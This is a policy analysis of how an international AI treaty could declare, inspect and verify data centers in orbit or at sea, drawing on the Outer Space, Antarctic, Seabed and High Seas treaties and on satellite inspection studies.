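The Outer Space Treaty gives states a right to inspect each other's facilities, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article XII requires stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles there to be open to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so the two sides can consult and take safety precautions. A data center on the Moon's surface would therefore have to admit inspectors from other parties that offered the same access. The article does not mention satellites in Earth orbit, so a data center there would be exempt.

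The treaty has had the same weakness on nuclear weapons since 1967. Article IV prohibits states from placing them in orbit, but space law provides no way to check compliance (Cardellini Leipertz, *Passing Through or Power Play?*, 2025). According to Huber, this is because the negotiators knew of no technology for inspecting satellites in space, and inspections on the ground would have exposed secret reconnaissance programs. In the year before the treaty opened for signature, 48 of 121 attempted orbital launches carried a reconnaissance satellite.

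Sharma writes in JURIST that several regulators privately acknowledge having no way to inspect or seize computers in orbit. A state can fly its own satellite near someone else's and photograph it, if it shows due regard for the other state's activities. But the experts at the Geneva meeting warned that inspecting a satellite without its owner's cooperation could escalate a conflict. The owner could also move the satellite away.

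They considered it politically unrealistic to reopen the Outer Space Treaty, and few expected states to negotiate a verification protocol for it soon. An AI treaty would require neither, because its parties could grant one another a right of inspection limited to their own satellites.

### How many inspectors a constellation would need

Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, calculated what it would take to check the Starlink constellation for hidden nuclear weapons. The study gives an idea of how much work it would take to inspect thousands of satellites for anything. It covers the 7,852 Starlink satellites that held steady orbits in March 2026 and leaves out 1,832 that seemed to be moving to or from their stations.

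In the simplest version, an inspector craft joins a satellite's orbit, stays within about 1.8 km of it and fires a weak beam of high-energy photons at it. If there is a warhead on board, the beam splits some of the atoms in the warhead's uranium or plutonium, and a detector on the inspector craft picks up the neutrons released. The beam needs about six minutes to deliver the permitted dose, which is less than 1% of the radiation the satellite would receive naturally in five years.

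Inspectors use most of their propellant traveling between satellites. Tilting an orbit by one degree requires a change in velocity of about 130 meters per second, and each inspector carries enough propellant for 5,000 meters per second. To save propellant, Huber's inspectors take advantage of the Earth's equatorial bulge, which makes each orbit slowly turn around the planet's axis at a rate that depends on altitude. An inspector can move slightly higher or lower, wait until its orbit lines up with the next satellite's, and then move back.

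Huber found that 69 of these craft could inspect all 7,852 satellites within five years, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead. Half of the craft could each inspect at least 141 satellites, but some could reach only one. Inspecting 67 satellites in awkward orbits took eleven craft, or 16% of the fleet. A state that put a data center in an orbit of its own could likewise force the other parties to dedicate one craft to inspecting it.

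A second design relies on fast flybys. Four craft with more powerful beams would stay at fixed altitudes and inspect satellites that happened to pass by, and 16 slower craft would cover the 239 satellites that the four couldn't reach. Huber thinks these four could also inspect a constellation of a million satellites. But they would need a laser that works in space and can fire 100,000 times a second, and nobody has built one.

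Checking a random sample takes less effort. Huber found that 17 of the slower craft could inspect a tenth of the constellation in five years. If a state has hidden one warhead, it has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and an inspector that visits the right satellite has a 90% chance of recognizing it. The chance of finding it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the chance of missing it is 0.91. If the state has hidden five, the inspectors have to miss all of them for the state to escape:

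1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.37

The 37% chance of discovery rises quickly with the number of hidden warheads:

| Hidden warheads | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 50 | 99% |

Huber argues that even 37% might be enough to deter a state, and compares the approach to nuclear safeguards, which also rely on sampling.

All of this depends on the owner's cooperation. Huber writes that a treaty would need, among other things, an annual quota of inspections, advance notice, and a period in which the satellite must hold its orbit. The parties would also have to agree on how close an inspector may come, when it must break off, and what happens after a suspicious result.

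### From warheads to chips

The routes would be much the same whatever the inspectors were looking for, although data centers would tend to be in different orbits. Huber's method is harder to use in dawn-dusk orbits because their planes all turn at the same rate, regardless of altitude, so an inspector cannot wait for another plane to line up with its own. This may not matter much if thousands of data centers share a few crowded planes. The method worked well for 400 Starlink satellites that presented the same problem but were in only 12 planes.

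The same sampling arithmetic applies in orbit. Suppose a state hid 1,000 H100-equivalents on 15 satellites of 100 kW each, in a constellation the size of Starlink. If inspectors visited a tenth of the constellation and could recognize an undeclared cluster 90% of the time, they would have a 76% chance of finding at least one of the hidden clusters. With a 50% recognition rate, the chance would fall to 54%. A single satellite with 67 H100-equivalents would go undetected nine times out of ten even at the 90% recognition rate.

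The chance of detection depends on the share of satellites inspected, so a larger constellation requires more visits. If inspectors visited 785 satellites, the number in Huber's sample, in a constellation of a million, their chance of finding one of the 15 would be about 1%.

The radiation signal can reveal a warhead because uranium and plutonium respond to the beam in a way that the ordinary materials of a satellite do not. It would not single out AI chips, which are made of silicon, copper and other materials found in the electronics of almost every satellite. Inspectors would also have a harder question to answer than whether a warhead is present. A declared computing satellite is supposed to have AI chips, so they would need to know how many.

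An inspecting spacecraft nearby could still measure a satellite's panels and radiators more precisely than a telescope on the ground could. Participants at the Geneva meeting discussed X-ray imaging, which needs a source on one side of the satellite and a detector on the other, with all three spacecraft in a line. An X-ray image might show rows of circuit boards but probably could not distinguish an AI chip from other processors. Nobody has demonstrated a way to count AI chips from outside a satellite.

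### Inspection before launch

Counting a satellite's chips is much easier before launch. Inspectors could open the satellite at the factory or launch site, compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration, seal the satellite and watch it until liftoff. The experts in Geneva listed launch-site inspections among the options for nuclear weapons, and Huber expects such inspections to be cost-effective, especially for satellites that are hard to reach in orbit.

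One inspection of a data center before launch could remain valid for the satellite's whole life. The owner of a building or a ship can bring in more chips after the inspectors leave, but adding chips to a satellite would take another launch and a docking, which other states could probably see. General complaints about access to satellites overlook this advantage. An article in the National Law Review says the assumption that auditors can inspect a system fails in orbit, but suggests certification before deployment as one remedy.

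Inspectors would have few places to visit. Forethought expects low-cost orbital computing to depend on SpaceX, so inspectors at its launch sites could cover most of the large satellites. The host state's power to refuse a launch would help inspectors get access. SpaceX also runs an AI lab, so other parties to the treaty would probably want their own inspectors at the launch sites instead of relying on the company's records.

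Inspectors could use sampling here too. A full Starship could carry about 37 satellites of 4 tonnes each. If the operator had put extra chips in ten of them and inspectors opened four at random, they would have a 73% chance of opening at least one of the ten. Over three such launches, the chance would be 98%. These figures assume that inspectors always notice the extra chips when they open a satellite that has them.

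Military satellites would be the main obstacle to inspection. According to Huber, reconnaissance satellites now account for only about 5% of launches, so exempting them would leave out a much smaller share than in the 1960s. But a state could hide AI chips on the exempted satellites. Inspections would also miss satellites launched before the treaty took effect, although most of those in low orbit would need replacing within about five years.

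### Chip records, ground stations and reports from the chips

Chip records could help detect satellites that inspectors never saw. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring the chip supply is practical because so few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues think that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. If the records showed that a company had received 1,000 chips and it could show inspectors only 900, investigators would have a reason to examine its recent launches.

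Records are less reliable for tracking small numbers of chips. A satellite needs only 16 H100s to reach the MIRI threshold, and a state could take that many from an old stockpile or a shipment without leaving a large gap in the records. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that diverting chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls.

Monitoring a ground station would show which satellites it communicates with and how much data they exchange. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a call for operators to disclose the number and orbits of their satellites and which ground stations they depend on. But the amount of data would reveal little about AI. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example in less than three minutes. If the operator encrypted the model, a monitor could not distinguish it from any other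 large file. An operator could also use lasers to bypass the monitored stations.

Signals from the chips themselves could also show where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of the earlier reply-time test in which each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key. The test might work well in orbit, because a satellite's position is predictable. When the satellite passes 500 km above a server, a signal needs at least 3.3 milliseconds to reach it and return. A chip on the ground 2,000 km away could not reply that fast. If the chip then replied equally fast to servers farther along the satellite's path, it would almost certainly be on board.

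Anyone who copied the key from the chip could put it in another device and fake the chip's location. A chip is hard to tamper with in orbit, but its owner could copy the key before launch, so inspectors would have to guard against that on the ground.

Chips or devices attached to them could also record what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues describe features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. Engineers would have to install the external devices before launch and make them last for years without repair. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. Even if they worked, they would cover only registered chips. A satellite with unregistered chips would send no reports, so other states would need chip records, informants or an inspection before launch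 to discover the chips.

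## Treaty clauses that would close the gaps

Evidence of an undeclared data center is of limited use unless the treaty settles which state should have declared it and what other states may do about it. Governments have agreed on such rules for other places where no state has undisputed sovereignty. None of those agreements is about computers, but an AI treaty could borrow some of their wording, and their record shows which duties governments tend to neglect.

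### Notice and inspection in Antarctica

*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) leaves seven countries' claims to parts of the continent unresolved, so it could not base reporting duties on who owns the land there. Article VII requires each party to give the others advance notice of expeditions to Antarctica by its ships or nationals, and of expeditions organized in or leaving from its territory. Each party must also report any station its nationals occupy and any military personnel or equipment it brings. If Norwegian scientists sailed to Antarctica from Chile on an Australian ship, all three countries would have to give notice.

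The same article lets observers from the original parties, and other parties that do substantial research in Antarctica, enter any station at any time. They can also inspect ships and aircraft, but only where these load or unload. Article VI preserves states' rights on the high seas inside the treaty area, so a data center drifting south of 60 degrees would be hard to inspect.

States have neglected their duty to give notice under the Antarctic Treaty. According to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, only 10 of the 29 decision-making parties filed every annual report over ten years, and almost none report their military personnel and equipment. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, while it was building its fifth station. American inspectors still saw the construction site in 2020. They gave the three stations on their route about 36 hours' notice, and all three let them see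 everything.

Inspections under the Antarctic Treaty are rare. CSIS counts 60 up to February 2020, or about one a year. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) reports that some facilities have never been inspected, largely because of the logistics. Australian observers inspected a French station in December 2023, the first inspection there since 1995, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. A data center in the middle of the Pacific would be just as expensive to reach.

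### Installations that nobody claims

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. It does not require declarations, but any party may observe another's activities there if it does not interfere with them. Article III, reproduced in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), also covers a structure whose owner nobody can identify by looking at it:

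1. The party with doubts notifies and questions the parties in the region and any others.
2. If a party turns out to be responsible, it has to consult and cooperate, and the parties concerned may agree on an inspection.
3. If nobody can establish who is responsible, the party that asked may inspect the structure. It has to invite the parties in the region to take part.
4. If a serious question remains after consultation, a party can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

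The procedure gives a state a reason to admit that it owns the structure, because a state that stays silent loses the chance to negotiate over an inspection. It would suit an unmarked platform or node better than a cabled capsule, because a cable usually leads to the country responsible. Its main weakness for this purpose is that it sets no deadlines, so a drifting node could be in another ocean before the inquiries ended.

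During the negotiations, smaller states doubted that they could check for violations, according to the overview in NTI's *Seabed Treaty*. The parties held review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and after informal talks in 1992 they saw no need for a fourth. No party is known to have used the procedure for unclaimed structures. The lack of known use is weak evidence about how well the procedure works, since states that wanted nuclear missiles at sea could put them on submarines.

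### Pirate radio

In the 1960s, broadcasters anchored ships off the coasts of Europe to avoid national rules on radio. Article 109 of UNCLOS later allowed several states to prosecute unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas: the ship's flag state, the state where an installation is registered, the broadcaster's own country, any country that can receive the program, and any country where authorized radio suffers interference. Each of these states may also arrest the people or the ship at sea and seize the equipment.

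An AI treaty could give similar powers to the flag state, the operator's home state and the states where customers use the ship's models. A ship that only trained a model would have no customers yet, so the treaty would need to link it to a state in some other way, such as by the origin of its chips. Flag states would probably accept such a rule only for ships of other parties that had accepted it too.

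European governments did much to curb offshore radio stations without boarding their ships. Under a 1965 European agreement, they made it an offense for their own people to supply, repair or advertise on the stations. Britain passed its law in 1967, and most of the stations off its coast closed. Radio Caroline kept broadcasting with supplies from the Netherlands, which had no such law until 1974. It went off the air in March 1968, when a Dutch company it had not paid towed its ships to Amsterdam. The station later returned, and in 1989 Dutch officials boarded its ship in the North Sea and removed broadcasting equipment.

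The episode suggests that a ban on supplies can close most such facilities, but that one nearby country outside the ban can keep a determined operator going. An AI cluster depends on fewer suppliers than a radio station did, at least for its chips.

### Boarding with the flag state's consent

Since 2004, the United States has signed agreements with 11 countries to speed up the boarding of ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. The countries include Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which run the three largest open registries. The flag state keeps the primary right to decide what happens to the ship, its cargo and its crew.

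To limit delay, the agreement with Liberia lets the United States assume it has permission to board a Liberian ship if Liberia acknowledges an American request but does not answer within two hours. Liberia has the same right toward American ships. The agreements do not cover AI chips, but countries that have accepted this procedure for weapons might accept it for data centers.

A flag state's permission to board does not always lead to an inspection. In 2011, the US Navy intercepted the *Light*, a Belize-flagged ship it suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. Belize had agreed to a boarding, but the crew refused several requests and the Americans did not use force. The ship turned back to North Korea, which stopped the delivery, but inspectors never found out what was on board. That would be a poor result under a treaty that required inspectors to count chips.

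### Chemical weapons on a ship and on the seabed

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. No country would destroy the most dangerous ones on its own territory, so the United States installed two treatment units on the *Cape Ray*, a government-owned cargo ship. The crew loaded about 600 tonnes in an Italian port in July 2014 and neutralized them in the Mediterranean in 42 days. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) were on board to verify the work.

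The operation shows that international inspectors can monitor an industrial process on a ship at sea, even a government ship, if its owner agrees. Conditions were unusually favorable because the UN Security Council had authorized other states to help remove and destroy the chemicals, and the United States wanted witnesses. The inspectors on the ship could check only what Syria had handed over. The OPCW later concluded that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017.

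Article III of the same convention has an exemption that drafters should be wary of copying. It lets each party decide whether to declare chemical weapons dumped at sea before 1985. After the Second World War, the Allies sank captured German stocks, including about 40,000 tonnes in the Baltic Sea, and fishing crews still bring some of them up. The exemption spared governments an expensive search, but it also left a large category of weapons outside the declaration requirement.

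An AI treaty could create a similar gap if it exempted data centers already at sea or in orbit when it took effect. Most satellites in low orbit would be gone within about five years, but a barge could last for decades, and its owner could replace the chips. The duty to declare should therefore cover existing facilities, with a longer deadline if necessary.

### What the High Seas Treaty already requires

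The newest precedent is the High Seas Treaty, an agreement under UNCLOS to protect marine life beyond national jurisdiction. According to the United Nations, it took effect on January 17, 2026, and its parties will hold their first conference in January 2027. It had 89 parties by May 2026, according to LSE's *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement*. The United States had signed but not ratified the treaty when it took effect.

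The treaty requires two kinds of notice. For one of them, under Article 12, anyone who plans to collect genetic material from marine life has to send details through a party to the treaty six months before collection, or as early as possible. The details include the area, the dates, the ship and the person in charge. The United Nations lists two of these notices so far. A data center collects no genetic material, so its operator would not need to send one.

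The rules on environmental impact are more relevant. They apply to planned activities under a party's "jurisdiction or control" on the high seas. The party must screen an activity if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment, or if its effects are unknown or poorly understood. If the party decides a full assessment is unnecessary, it must publish the relevant information through an online clearing-house.

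A single 30 kW node would probably be too small to need screening. But a government could say that the effects of a fleet of 750 of Panthalassa's planned 200 kW nodes, enough for about 100,000 H100-equivalents, were poorly understood because such a fleet would be new. Other states could then learn who planned to operate the fleet and where, but not how many AI chips it would carry. The rules also exempt warships and other government ships in non-commercial service.

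The clearing-house is still being set up. The Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* described it as not yet fully developed two months after the treaty took effect. In April, delegates agreed on how to make it operational (IISD 2026). At very little cost, an AI treaty could ask parties to send its technical body a copy of any notice about computing equipment.

### An order of declarers

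The broad formulas for a treaty's scope can give several states a duty to declare the same facility without saying which goes first. A clause could settle this with a list. The duty would fall on the first of these states that is a party:

1. The state whose government runs the facility for its own non-commercial use.
2. The state whose land, ports or territorial sea it is in, unless it is a ship passing through.
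3. The coastal state, if the facility is anchored, moored or fixed in that state's EEZ or on its continental shelf.
4. The state whose flag it flies or whose register it is on.
5. The operator's home state.
6. The home state of the owner's ultimate parent company.
7. The state from which it was launched or last left port.

If the first state missed the deadline, it would be in breach, and the next state would have to declare the facility too. Parties would therefore need to see which facilities were on the register, but not necessarily their locations.

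Under the list, no one has to decide whether a moored barge is a ship or an installation, because the coastal state comes first in either case. The list also puts a navy's platform under the navy's own government, which knows what is on it. A drifting node would remain the flag state's responsibility even if it crossed in and out of an EEZ.

Maritime powers might object that the third entry gives coastal states authority over foreign ships. The Antarctic and Seabed Treaties each contain a clause preserving the parties' legal positions on disputed claims, and an AI treaty could include a similar one. Declaring a barge would then create no new right to board it. The other states on the list would have to send the declaring state any information it lacked.

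Drafters would also have to decide whether to put the list in the treaty's main text or in an annex. Under the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, every party must accept an amendment to the main text, while the parties' conference can revise annexes on the recommendation of a 15-member council. An annex would be easier to update for a new kind of facility, but governments may not want others to be able to impose new duties on them by vote.

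### Companies, launches and transfers

A second clause would require each party to make its nationals and companies report any covered facility they own or operate anywhere, including through foreign subsidiaries. The clause borrows the Antarctic Treaty's reference to nationals. The company's home state would send the technical body a short report with the facility's registration number and the number of chips. If the flag state had not declared the facility, the technical body would learn of it from this report.

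The state a facility departs from can best count its chips. A third clause could require that state to give 30 days' notice before anyone launches a covered cluster into orbit or takes one out to sea, and to let inspectors see the hardware. The notice would name the operator, the future flag or registry, and the planned orbit or operating area. A six-month notice period, as in the High Seas Treaty, would be hard to reconcile with frequent launches. One notice per rocket would be manageable, since even 145 Starship launches a year would mean about three notices a week.

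A fourth clause would define a transfer as any change of owner, operator, flag or registry, or any move that changed which state came first on the list. Both the old and the new state would give 14 days' notice, the period in the MIRI draft. A satellite circling the Earth would not trigger the rule, but a barge leaving its mooring in Chile's EEZ for the high seas would trigger it once.

Leases need different treatment because a customer might rent 16 H100-equivalents for an afternoon, and a requirement to give two weeks' notice would make that impossible. Drafters could set a higher threshold for leases or have operators list their large customers in the regular 90-day update.

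### Inspection and supplies

Under a fifth clause, a party could register a ship or satellite carrying a covered cluster only if the owner accepted inspection in advance. The party would give its own consent at the same time. If inspectors asked to board a ship and the flag state did not reply within a set time, they could board, as under the agreement with Liberia. That agreement allows two hours, which would be unnecessarily short for a ship several days' sail from the nearest inspector, so the clause could allow 24 hours.

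The MIRI draft's challenge inspections need some changes to cover these facilities. The duty to grant access should rest on the state that declared the facility, or should have declared it, because a ship on the high seas is not in any nation's territory. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in a party's "territory". Read literally, that limit would not cover ships on the high seas, and a flag state with thousands of ships might want one that did.

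A satellite's owner would have to accept inspection before launch, while inspectors can still open the satellite. If parties found a facility that no state claimed, they could use the Seabed Treaty's procedure with a deadline of perhaps two weeks, after which any party could inspect the facility.

An owner could avoid these clauses by registering its data center in a country outside the treaty, but a party to the treaty could forbid its own companies to do that. Deep-sea mining offers a small precedent. Lily and colleagues found that the Cook Islands requires the mining companies it sponsors to use ships on "a reputable shipping registry", while other sponsoring states' laws do not seem to address the point.

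The sixth clause would ban parties and their companies from supplying an undeclared facility with chips, launches, towing, power, data links, repairs or insurance. The Seabed Treaty already forbids its parties to assist any state, including a non-party, in placing banned weapons. Suppliers would need a way to tell which facilities were declared, so the technical body could issue each declared facility a certificate with a number that suppliers could check without learning the facility's location.

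### The five test cases under these clauses

If every state involved joined the treaty, each of the five test cases would have one primary declarer:

| Facility | Declares first | Next in line | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite with leased chips | C, the state of registry | A, the operator's state | Launch notice from B; lease in the operator's update |
| Liberian barge in Chile's EEZ | Chile | Liberia, then Canada | Company report from Canada; notice from the port it left |
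| Capsule in China's territorial sea | China | Nobody outside China | None from another state |
| Liberian node on the high seas | Liberia | The United States | Company report from the United States; notice from the port it left |
| US satellite sold to a Kenyan company | The United States | Kenya | Notice of the sale from both; company report from Kenya |

The sold satellite shows why the parties should be able to transfer the duty to declare by agreement. Kenya cannot register the satellite under the space treaties, but nothing in them prevents it from taking over the declaration under an AI treaty. Kenya would be better placed to declare the satellite because the company's records are there. The United States would still have to declare it if Kenya did not.

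Suppose instead that the first state in each row never joined the treaty. Company A's home state would then declare the first satellite, Liberia the barge, the United States the node, and Kenya the satellite it bought. These states could order their own companies to report, or could refuse to register the barge, even if the non-party did not cooperate.

The capsule was the easiest case under every scope formula, but China is the only state that would have to declare it, because its owner, location and cable are all Chinese. The United States would likewise be the only state to declare an American capsule off California. If the state involved did not join the treaty, or joined and hid the capsule, ranking the states that must declare would not help. Other parties would have to rely on detection, records of chip sales and the right to inspect coastal waters. The Seabed Treaty offers no model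 for such inspections, because its right of observation starts beyond the 12-mile zone.

### Paperwork and military secrecy

Filing several reports on one facility would take time, and the reports would sometimes contradict each other. If a flag state declared 67 H100-equivalents and the operator's home state reported 200, someone would have to find out whether a chip was missing from the register or the two governments had counted different kinds of operations. But most large facilities would need few extra reports. The US government, for example, could normally file all the reports on SpaceX's satellites.

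The greater risk is that governments would stop filing reports, as many have in Antarctica. Requiring the full inventory from only one state and short reports from the others would help. The technical body could also publish the names of parties with overdue reports without revealing anything about their data centers.

Armed forces would have stronger objections. A declaration could reveal where a warship was or what its computers were for, and a government might refuse to sign a treaty that required one. Exempting warships, as the High Seas Treaty does, would be the easiest way to win such a government's support, but it would also let any navy keep an undeclared cluster on a warship.

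Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the two countries declared the missiles on their submarines and let inspectors visit submarine bases, but did not disclose where the submarines were at sea. An AI treaty could include a similar compromise, with navies declaring each ship's home port and the number of AI chips aboard, and admitting inspectors at the port. However, counting chips inside a warship's computer rooms might expose more secrets than checking a missile tube, and a navy could load more chips after the inspectors left. Some governments would probably still refuse these terms.

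### Would a ban be simpler?

A treaty could instead prohibit covered clusters in orbit and beyond the territorial sea. Inspectors who found one would not have to check it against a register, because its presence alone would be a violation. The Seabed Treaty works this way, and states agreed to it before anyone was known to have put nuclear weapons on the seabed. A ban on AI clusters on the high seas would likewise affect very few existing projects, mainly Panthalassa's.

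The MIRI draft already comes close to banning covered clusters in orbit, since it requires inspectors to have physical access to every one. It also requires operators to switch off AI hardware that the technical body cannot verify well enough, and inspections or other approved methods would then have to confirm that it stays off.

But a ban would mainly save parties the work of keeping a register. The treaty would still need most of the other clauses. It would have to specify which state must stop a Canadian company's Liberian-flagged barge, and parties would have to check that an ordinary internet satellite did not carry 16 H100-equivalents.

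A ban would also be hard to negotiate. The United States has just licensed Starmind and would be unlikely to give it up to simplify paperwork. Mocean's planned wave-powered units in the EEZ would become illegal too, even if the coastal state wanted them and could inspect them easily.

A conditional ban would be more practical for most agreements. Parties would prohibit covered clusters in orbit unless inspectors had examined and sealed them before launch, and covered clusters on the high seas unless the flag state had consented to boarding. SpaceX could still launch satellites that passed through this process, but an uninspected satellite would be illegal whatever its chips were doing. A stricter treaty that aimed to stop nearly all large-scale AI training would have more reason to choose a full ban, because one 100 kW satellite could complete a run above the MIRI draft's limit within months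 and nobody could board it to stop the run.
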